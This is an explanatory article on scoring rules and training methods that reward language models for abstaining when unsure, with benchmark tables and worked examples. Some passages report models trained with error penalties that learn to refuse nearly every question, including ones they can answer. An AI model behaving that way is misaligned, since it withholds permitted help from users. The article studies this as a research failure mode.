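A model could perhaps guess on tests but not elsewhere, as students guess in exams without making up facts in conversation. The GPT-5 model in the SimpleQA rerun did so to some extent, abstaining on 63% of questions when it got no scoring instructions and on 1.5% when told to guess. But test questions often look like ordinary ones, and accuracy doesn't reward a model for behaving differently outside a test. The habit of guessing also spreads from one subject to another. Qwen stopped abstaining on biomedical questions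 after training on general ones, and Shi and colleagues' models carried the habit from mathematics to factual questions.

Telling a model that errors are penalised may not be enough to stop it guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which eleven leading models could abstain on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. The prompt included the penalty for a wrong answer and an instruction to maximise the expected score. As the penalty rose from 1 to 100 points, the break-even confidence rose from 50% to 99%, but the models still almost never abstained and made about as many errors as before. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA did abstain more as the penalty rose, but not enough to keep their scores above zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points.

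## Scores that give credit for "I don't know"

Examiners penalised wrong answers from people long before anyone scored a language model. For years the SAT, an admissions test for American universities, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and minus a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, for example. *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014), a post on the blog Math with Bad Drawings, objects to the popular name "guessing penalty" because a marker sees only the wrong answer and can't tell a guess from a slip in reasoning.

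Each question had five options, so a blind guess had a 1 in 5 chance of being right and was worth 1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 points on average, the same as a blank. With k options, a penalty of 1/(k − 1) makes a blind guess worth 0 points on average, and the break-even confidence is then 1/k, or 20% on the SAT.

A student who can rule out even one option should therefore guess. Suppose two students have the same knowledge, and on 20 questions each can rule out two of the five options. A guess among the remaining three is worth 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 of a point on average. The bolder student guesses every time and gains 3.3 points on average, while the cautious one leaves all 20 blank and gains nothing. This difference comes entirely from their willingness to take a risk. Without a penalty, neither student would have a reason to leave a blank, so their scores on these questions would differ only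 by luck.

In 2014, the College Board announced that it would drop the SAT's penalty for wrong answers (*SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers*, Los Angeles Times, 2014). According to Education Week (2014), it wanted to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies" and let students give their best answer to every question without fear of losing points. The same redesign cut the options per question from five to four, so a penalty would have had to be a third of a point to cancel the expected gain from blind guessing.

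That reasoning suits an exam, where a wrong answer harms nobody and the university wants to know what the student has learned. It suits a language model less well, because users may act on its wrong answers. The SAT's way of setting the size of the penalty doesn't suit a model either. A blind guess at a stranger's birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, so a penalty of 1/364 of a point cancels the expected gain from guessing. A penalty that small would discourage almost no guesses. A model's penalty has to be based on the harm an error does rather than the odds of a lucky guess.

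### Scoring the confidence itself

In another approach, the test-taker always gives an answer and a confidence c, instead of choosing whether to answer or abstain. The evaluator then scores c. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating one's true confidence gives a better expected score than stating any other number.

The Brier score is the best-known example. It equals (c − o)², where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right:

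| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest 70% gives the best expected score. Honesty is best for any true probability p, because the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the first is zero only when c = p. If the evaluator used the plain distance between c and o instead of its square, stating 100% would give an expected score of 0.30 and the honest 70% would give 0.42, so exaggerating would give the better score.

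Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten language models for their confidence on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.79, all worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by stating 50% every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that were easier for the models, eight of the ten scored better than 0.25.

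However, a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score and a perfect calibration error. If all its answers were correct but its confidence were still 0%, it would get the worst possible Brier score, 1. The Brier score also doesn't cover the decision about which answers to show, which a chatbot has to make itself.

### Stating the penalty in the question

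SimpleQA already separated errors from abstentions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) have a grader mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They describe the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those on which it isn't confident. But Kalai and colleagues point out that many developers still quote plain accuracy on the test.

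Subtracting points for errors afterwards has a drawback of its own, because the model has to guess how large the penalty is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on 50 questions and a 40% chance on another 50, and knows it:

| Policy | Points with L = 0 | Points with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 65 | 30 |
| Answers only the first 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Knows the penalty and adapts | 65 | 40 |

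If the model isn't given L, no single policy does best on both tests. A low score may then mean that the model's confidence estimates were poor, or only that it answered as if the penalty were different from the one the evaluator used. Developers' instructions rarely specify the penalty. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't quantify the differences.

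Kalai and colleagues propose open-rubric questions, which include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. An evaluator can add these rules to any existing question, for example that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For an ordinary accuracy test, the evaluator would instruct the model to make its best guess.

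The line can also reward abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 75% confidence, as with L = 3. Subtracting t (here 0.75) from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns these three values into 1, −3 and 0. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version because they found it simpler to understand, and a small comparison suggested that models did about equally well with either.

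Open rubrics have a close mathematical link to the Brier score. Imagine a model that always follows the break-even rule and meets every reward t from 0 to 1 equally often. With confidence c, it answers whenever t is below c and takes the reward otherwise. Averaging over all t gives

(1 + o)/2 − (c − o)²/2

The second term is half the Brier score, so testing at many penalties rewards accurate confidence, as the Brier score does. The first term adds credit for having the right answer, so a model that is always wrong with 0% confidence now gets 0.5, and one that is always right with full confidence gets 1. Testing at many penalties also shows whether the model answers or abstains in line with its confidence, which the Brier score can't show.

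### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues wanted to see whether open rubrics would change what developers have reason to build. They took a simple method for reducing hallucination and checked which scores it improved. In this method, a model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first one, and if not, the model abstains. The researchers tried this in February 2026 with four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

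Each cell below gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it. The first two columns use the plain questions, and the last two add the open rubric.

| Model | Plain, L = 0 | Plain, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
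| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. The check cut that share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, avoiding 19 errors per 100 questions but losing 10 right answers. GPT-5 avoided 30 errors and lost 7 right answers, Grok 4 avoided 32 and lost 13, and Claude Opus 4.5 avoided 10 and lost 3. The check is worth having for all four models whenever the penalty for an error is more than about half a point.

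With the open rubric, the check raised every score. But at L = 1 it raised scores at least as much with the plain questions, so the penalty made the check worthwhile there whether or not the models knew about it. At L = 0, a model told never to abstain can't use a check that makes it abstain, so the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains of 1 or 2 points there come from having a second try.

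The stronger argument for stating the penalty is its effect on the models without any check. At L = 1, Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18 because they withheld more of their doubtful answers. At L = 0, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt said that wrong answers carried no penalty, so its plain accuracy had understated what it could get right. Of the two small OpenAI models, o4-mini was more accurate on plain questions, but the small GPT-5 model led by 21.8% to 20.2% when the prompt told both to guess.

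The researchers also set L to 3 and 9, the penalties at which all four models scored below zero without the check. A model scores above zero only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds the break-even confidence. At L = 9, more than a tenth of each model's answers were wrong, even though the question included an instruction to abstain unless at least 90% sure. Gemini 3 Pro's replies to the plain questions would score about −0.13 on average at L = 3 and −1.8 at L = 9. The check improved the scores at both penalties too, though it takes three calls to the model instead of one.

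Plain questions are closer to everyday use, since users rarely state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues add that a plain test with a different hidden penalty for each question could measure whether a model recognises which errors are serious, which an open rubric can't. But someone would have to put a number on each kind of harm. The three categories Kalai and colleagues use also leave out hedged replies such as "I would guess...".

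### Whether models respond to the penalty

An open rubric works only if models act on it. Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether they do, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. They prompted the model to act as a careful expert test-taker, told it the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and asked for an answer with a numerical confidence. They used Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, which is a set of school mathematics problems.

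Across this range, the models' abstention rate and stated confidence barely changed. Confidence should stay stable, since a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. But the break-even confidence rises from 9% to 99%, so a model that used its confidence to decide whether to answer would have abstained far more often at the highest penalties.

Because the models stated their confidence, the researchers could calculate the score each would have earned if a simple program had applied the break-even rule to those numbers to decide whether to answer. The table shows scores for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. Scores are points divided by 1 + L, which keeps results at different penalties on a similar scale.

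| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score as the model chose | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% but mostly answered, even at penalties where answering was justified only with at least 91% confidence. Applying the rule recovers nearly all of its losses. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence is so inflated that it still gives many wrong answers under the rule. None of the ten models scored above zero on this exam at high penalties, with or without the rule. On GPQA Diamond, where confidence was more accurate, the rule raised all ten models' scores by 0.02 to 0.16, averaged over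 all the penalties.

A second version of the prompt, which told the models to abstain if their confidence was too low, made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the number a model states may not match whatever internal signal drives its choice. The tests were also fairly small, with 128 questions per penalty on two of the three sets, and all ten models date from 2025. Still, *Honesty over Accuracy* found the same lack of response to penalties in eleven leading models.

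The four models on SimpleQA, by contrast, did abstain more as the threshold rose. The wording may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues deliberately never revealed the break-even confidence, so their models had to derive it from the points, while the sample rubric from Kalai and colleagues states it. The questions may also matter, because it may be easier to tell whether one can recall a vice president's years in office than whether one can solve a hard physics problem. No experiment has yet varied the wording and the questions separately on the same models. Until one does, an evaluator who wants to measure caution rather than skill at working out thresholds should state the threshold as well as the points.

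### AA-Omniscience

The most prominent test with a built-in error penalty is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), justifies penalising errors in this test but not in every test by arguing that a failed attempt at a new software feature can still be useful, whereas an invented fact never is.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. A program wrote questions on 42 topics from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models, which left 6,000. Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident and adds that abstaining is better than being wrong. It doesn't give the size of the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open.

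A second model sorts the replies into four groups. When the question asks for the energy content of a type of coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. The net score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

This is the L = 1 rule on a scale from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers and abstentions both earn zero.

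At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. The most cautious of the 36 models still attempted 42% of the questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

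In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the company dropped questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, so most models score lower than before without having got worse. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads the new version with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The last leaders on the old questions were GPT-6 Astra with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 43, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience* page. The gap between 44 and 67 doesn't measure progress, because both the questions and the models differ. The company also moved to a newer grading model in August 2026, which it reports shifted most models' overall index scores by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

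Some of the questions are public, so a developer could train a model on them. There is little sign of this so far. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

### A hallucination rate that can rise as a model improves

Alongside the net score, the company reports a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. This rate is meant to show how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one. The table combines published results with shares calculated from them. The last column leaves out partly correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2 was tested on the newer questions.

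| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 13 | 88% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% | 13% |

Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate is nearly twice that of Claude 4.1 Opus, but the answers each model gave were about equally likely to be false. Claude Fable 5.2 also has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, although only 13% of its answers are wrong.

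This happens because the denominator includes only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. A new version correctly answers 20 of the questions the old one abstained on, so it now gets 70 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 20. The error rate among its answers drops from 17% to 12.5%, but its hallucination rate rises to 10/30, or 33%.

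The rate also favours models that seldom answer, and a program that always abstains would get 0%. On the original questions, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. On version 1.1, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 share the lowest rate, 4%, and a small model called LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%. The rate does describe what a model tends to do when it lacks the answer, but it is misleading as a ranking of how far users can trust what they read unless accuracy is reported with it.

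### What the Intelligence Index rewards

Artificial Analysis does put the two together in its Intelligence Index. In version 4.0, accuracy and the hallucination rate each counted for 6.25% of the total, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In version 5.0 the weights are 10% and 5%, as Raschka confirms in *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Out of 100 index points, the test therefore contributes

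10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

The next table applies the published formula to a model that gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 9. These results almost exactly match those of Claude Fable 5.2, if Claude's partly correct answers count as abstentions. The table also scores three slightly different sets of results. The calculation is a worked example and does not come from Artificial Analysis.

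| Change | Right | Wrong | Abstained | From accuracy | From hallucination rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 12 | 9 | 7.90 | 2.14 | 10.04 |
| One abstention becomes right | 80 | 12 | 8 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| One abstention becomes wrong | 79 | 13 | 8 | 7.90 | 1.90 | 9.80 |
| Three right answers become abstentions | 76 | 12 | 12 | 7.60 | 2.50 | 10.10 |

Replacing one more abstention with a correct answer lowers the total score. The model gains 0.10 points for accuracy but loses 0.14 because its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%. It could even gain a little by abstaining on three questions it answered correctly. Answering any of the remaining questions would reduce the score whether the answer was right or wrong, so no level of confidence justifies it.

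Calculus shows that turning abstentions into right answers lowers the total whenever the hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions the model doesn't get right. Here the hallucination rate is 57%, and twice the share not right is 42%. A hallucination rate can't exceed 100%, so the problem arises only for models with more than 50% accuracy. No model was that accurate when the test came out, but the best ones are now well past 50%. Under the equal weights of version 4.0, the hallucination rate only had to exceed the share not right, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro (88% against 47%).

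A change of 0.04 points is too small to alter anyone's choice of model, and a developer who turns wrong answers into abstentions still raises the total. But the change is in the wrong direction, and a weighted sum of right and wrong answers would avoid this problem. The net score is one such sum, and every extra right answer raises it.

The net score still fixes the penalty at one point, and the ranking depends on that choice. At L = 9, Claude Fable 5.2's results would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 points per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the two models with a 4% hallucination rate, can't have answered more than about 4% of the questions wrongly. Even if it got only 10% right, it would score about −22 and rank above Claude Fable 5.2, although it trails at L = 1. Artificial Analysis could publish the score at several penalties from the counts it already has. That would still not show how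 either model behaves when an error loses nine points, because neither was told of that penalty before deciding which questions to answer.

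## Training a system to abstain

A scoring rule that gives credit for abstaining can also serve as a training target. In the simplest design, though, an engineer trains a classifier or language model only to answer, then adds a separate confidence score and threshold. With learned abstention, the system learns when to withhold an answer. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) argues that a system that may abstain can concentrate on the cases it is able to get right instead of trying to fit them all. A practical advantage of the separate threshold is that an operator can change coverage by adjusting it, without retraining the model.

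### A loss that training can follow

In Chow's formulation, an error has a loss of 1, an abstention a loss of d and a right answer a loss of 0. Training can't minimise this loss directly. A learning algorithm changes a classifier's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, but this loss changes only when the classifier's decision changes. Suppose a program reports "tumour" when a scan scores above 0.5, reports "no tumour" below −0.5 and abstains in between, with d = 0.2. If a scan that shows a tumour scores 0.1, the loss is 0.2. Raising the score to 0.3 would be an improvement, but the loss would still be 0.2, so it doesn't show which direction to change the weights.

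Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a sloped substitute that leads to the same decisions. Bartlett and Wegkamp proposed one for two categories in *Classification with a Reject Option Using a Hinge Loss* (2008). Let z be the score if the scan shows a tumour and the negative of the score if it doesn't, so that a positive z is on the correct side. The surrogate loss is

- 0 if z is at least 1
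- 1 − z if z is between 0 and 1
- 1 − az if z is negative, where a = (1 − d)/d

With d = 0.2, both a and the matching error penalty L are 4. Suppose scans of a certain kind show a tumour with probability q. Raising their score from 0 towards 1 lowers the average loss by q per unit for the scans with a tumour and raises it by 4(1 − q) per unit for the others. The overall average therefore falls only if q is above 0.8. By the same reasoning, lowering the score from 0 reduces the average loss only if q is below 0.2. When q is between 0.2 and 0.8, the best score is 0, and the program abstains. Minimising the surrogate therefore reproduces Chow's rule, and the surrogate has a slope for training to follow at almost every score that needs to change.

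Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, train two functions together, one that classifies and one that decides whether to release the answer, and derive a surrogate loss for the pair. If the classifier's probabilities were correct, Chow's rule would make the second function unnecessary. The second function can help when the classifier is too simple to match the true boundary. For example, a classifier with a straight boundary is least confident near that line, but if the true boundary curves, many of its errors are farther from the line, where a confidence threshold can miss them.

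### SelectiveNet

SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, brought joint training to deep networks. Three output heads share one network. The prediction head chooses a category, the selection head gives a number g between 0 and 1 that controls whether to release the answer, and an auxiliary head also predicts the category. The loss, as *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes it, is a weighted average of two parts:

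α × (selective risk + λ × coverage penalty) + (1 − α) × auxiliary loss

Suppose four images have prediction losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, an average of 0.65. If g is 1 for the first three and 0.2 for the last, coverage is 80% and the selective risk, weighted by g, falls to 0.31. Answering only for the first image would reduce the risk to 0.1, but coverage would fall to 25%. With a target of 80%, a squared penalty and λ = 32, that shortfall would add 9.7 to the loss. The auxiliary head is trained on every image, so the shared network doesn't stop learning from difficult images early in training. After training, the system uses only the prediction and selection heads.

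On CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, SelectiveNet had a 2.43% error rate, versus 2.89% for an ordinary network with a softmax threshold, according to figures collected in *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020). But SelectiveNet's joint training changes both the classifier and the rule for when to abstain, so the lower error could come from either.

*Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) examined methods that add a selection head or an extra "abstain" category to a classifier. It found that the gains came from joint training, which produced classifiers that generalised better to new images, and not from the selection mechanisms. Ignoring those mechanisms and ranking answers by the classifier's own scores improved results further.

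*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) reports results on one dataset that are even less favourable to the selection head. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 12.8% using its own head to choose which predictions to release, and 12.7% using the same network's softmax outputs instead. An ordinary network with a softmax threshold had 13.0%. These differences are within the reported margin of 0.4 points, so SelectiveNet showed hardly any gain on that dataset.

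### Imitating "I don't know"

A language model can learn to abstain by imitating examples in which the right reply is "I don't know". R-Tuning (Zhang et al., 2024), the best-known method of this kind, first tests the model on the training questions to find out which ones it can answer. In the original version, the model then learns to give the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if its own answer was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

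In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version as a baseline. They drew 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". They then trained the model on the edited set.

The labels describe what the model knew before training, and they can go out of date as it learns. Abstention can also spread to tasks the model could do before training. After training on factual questions, Wei and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B declined 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and solved 2%, down from 83% before training.

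### Three rewards

Reinforcement learning doesn't need these labels, because the model's own attempts show which questions it can answer. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so abstaining is better. With a binary reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, the same answer still earns −0.2 on average, but abstaining earns −1, so guessing is better.

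As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, training compares several replies to the same question. Suppose a model gives ten replies, of which two are right, three are wrong and five are "I don't know", so its answers are right 40% of the time. The table shows how far each kind of reply is above or below the group's average reward:

| Reply | Number | Three rewards | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
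| Right | 2 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Wrong | 3 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| "I don't know" | 5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

Training makes replies with positive scores more likely. When correct answers, abstentions and errors each have their own reward, the model learns to give the right answer and also abstains slightly more. It learns to avoid abstentions as strongly as errors when the reward is binary.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are Llama's results on CRAG when it could read retrieved documents:

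| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three rewards | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL produced half as many wrong answers as the binary reward, and about four fewer right answers per 100 questions. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

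### Changing the reward for abstaining

If abstaining earns r instead of 0, the break-even confidence becomes (1 + r)/2. With an abstention reward of −0.5, the model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above 25%, and with a reward of 0.5, only when it is above 75%. When Wei and colleagues tried these rewards, the abstention rate on CRAG was 15% at −0.5, 24% at 0 and 34% at 0.5.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found a much stronger effect in one of two small models that they trained on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

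| Abstention reward | Break-even confidence | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining. Qwen changed more gradually, but at a reward of 0 it gave as many wrong answers as before training and about ten fewer right ones per 100 questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

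In open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never abstained before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. With an abstention reward of −0.25, it still answered every problem and got 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues then taught another copy to abstain before reinforcement learning, by replacing a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". That copy abstained on 39% of the test problems, but 43% of the answers it gave were wrong, so it was both less useful and less accurate than the copy that answered everything.

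Zhang and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining gave little control over coverage. They trained separate TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for each of nine combinations of model and question set. In eight of the nine, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B even answered slightly more questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, when the reward was highest (23% against 19%). In a further test, coverage was nearly full at a reward of −1, dropped sharply at −0.9, and changed little at higher rewards.

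The way the training method scales rewards probably explains part of this. The method takes the difference between each reply's reward and the group average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, this cancels out the size of the gap between their rewards, so a reward of −0.9 for abstaining has the same effect as one of 0.5. The exact reward matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and Zhang and colleagues drew only five replies per question, which makes such groups less likely.

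### Why a model can stop answering altogether

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, propose a cause for the more extreme failure, in which a model learns to decline everything. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question, and write it as σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts. Two forces act on v:

- The reward pushes it by p(1 − p) × m, where m is the average score from answering.
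- A penalty for moving away from the original model, which is standard in this kind of training, pulls it back by p(1 − p) × β(v − v₀), where v₀ is the starting value and β sets the strength of the pull.

The push to answer and the pull of the penalty meant to keep the model near its original behaviour both contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Both forces therefore fade as the model stops answering, leaving almost no push to start again.

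Penalising errors can teach a model to abstain even on questions it can answer, because training on some questions also changes its behaviour on others. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A right answer earns 1 point, an error loses L = 4.5 points, and abstaining scores zero. Answering an easy question then earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The hard questions therefore push the model to answer less more than seven times as strongly as the easy ones push it to answer more. If it hasn't yet learned to tell them apart, it stops answering either kind. Its average reward rises from about −1.5 towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like progress.

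Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a training mix on which answering every question lost points. They tracked 500 questions that the model got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as fast, stayed low for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. The models in these tests used their first token to choose between answering and refusing, so the results might differ for refusals in free text.

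*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar collapses. A small Qwen3 model that earned 1 point for solving a mathematics problem, 0.4 for abstaining and 0 for an error learned to abstain on every training problem. A small network in a maze also collapsed, always going to a safe square instead of the goal when the reward for the safe square was 0.3 or more.

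Grouped rewards can also change the penalty the designer chose. If one of eight replies is a wrong answer and seven are abstentions, the wrong answer is √7, or about 2.6, standard deviations below the average whether it lost 1 point or 9. When answers are rare, every penalty therefore acts like L = 1, and the break-even confidence goes back to 50%. This doesn't affect TruthRL, which uses L = 1. Che and colleagues add that TruthRL's training questions may not have met the condition for collapse. Before training, Llama with retrieved documents scored slightly above zero on CRAG, so answering nearly everything didn't lose points there.

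The theory fits Granite's slide to 100% abstention better than it fits Zhang and colleagues' TruthRL models, which settled at answer rates between 19% and 92% depending on the model and question set. Zhang and colleagues cite the theory to explain why models trained to abstain end up in a narrow range of answer rates, but it doesn't directly explain why a model's answer rate should settle at a level that barely changes when the reward does.

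### Rewarding honest confidence

One remedy is to have the model answer every question during training and state its confidence, then apply a threshold afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, the rewards are as follows:

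| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.20 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stating 100% confidence earns the same reward as answering does under TruthRL, and stating 0% earns the same as abstaining. A model with a 40% chance of being right does better than either by stating 40%. When the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², where p is its chance of being right. This reward rises with p, so the model also has a reason to find the best answer. The Brier score alone wouldn't give it that reason, because a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score.

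Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. RLCR was almost as accurate as training for accuracy alone (62.1% against 63.0%), and it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 points to 3. The ranking score, which matters more for abstention, rose from 0.50 to 0.69. On six other sets of questions, the ranking score was about the same as on HotpotQA, but the gap was 21 points. On mathematics, RLCR's ranking score was 0.67, well below the 0.78 of a second model trained only to judge the first one's answers.

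Che and colleagues used a similar reward with more weight on correctness, because p² hardly rises when p is close to zero. They read the model's confidence from its activations with a linear probe instead of asking the model for a number. On the training mix that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

### Where the gains of learned abstention come from

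Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether a model that learns to abstain is better at choosing what to withhold or simply better at answering. At a coverage of c, they split the selective risk like this:

selective risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the error rate before any abstention. A, answering ability, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of answers given. D, distinguishing ability, is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong.

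In the earlier example of a model that gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, a threshold and a training method each withhold 20 answers, 15 of them wrong, so D is 0.75 for both. A is 0 for the threshold and 5/80, or 0.0625, for the training method. This difference in A accounts for the whole difference in risk, which is 19% for the threshold and 12.5% for the training method.

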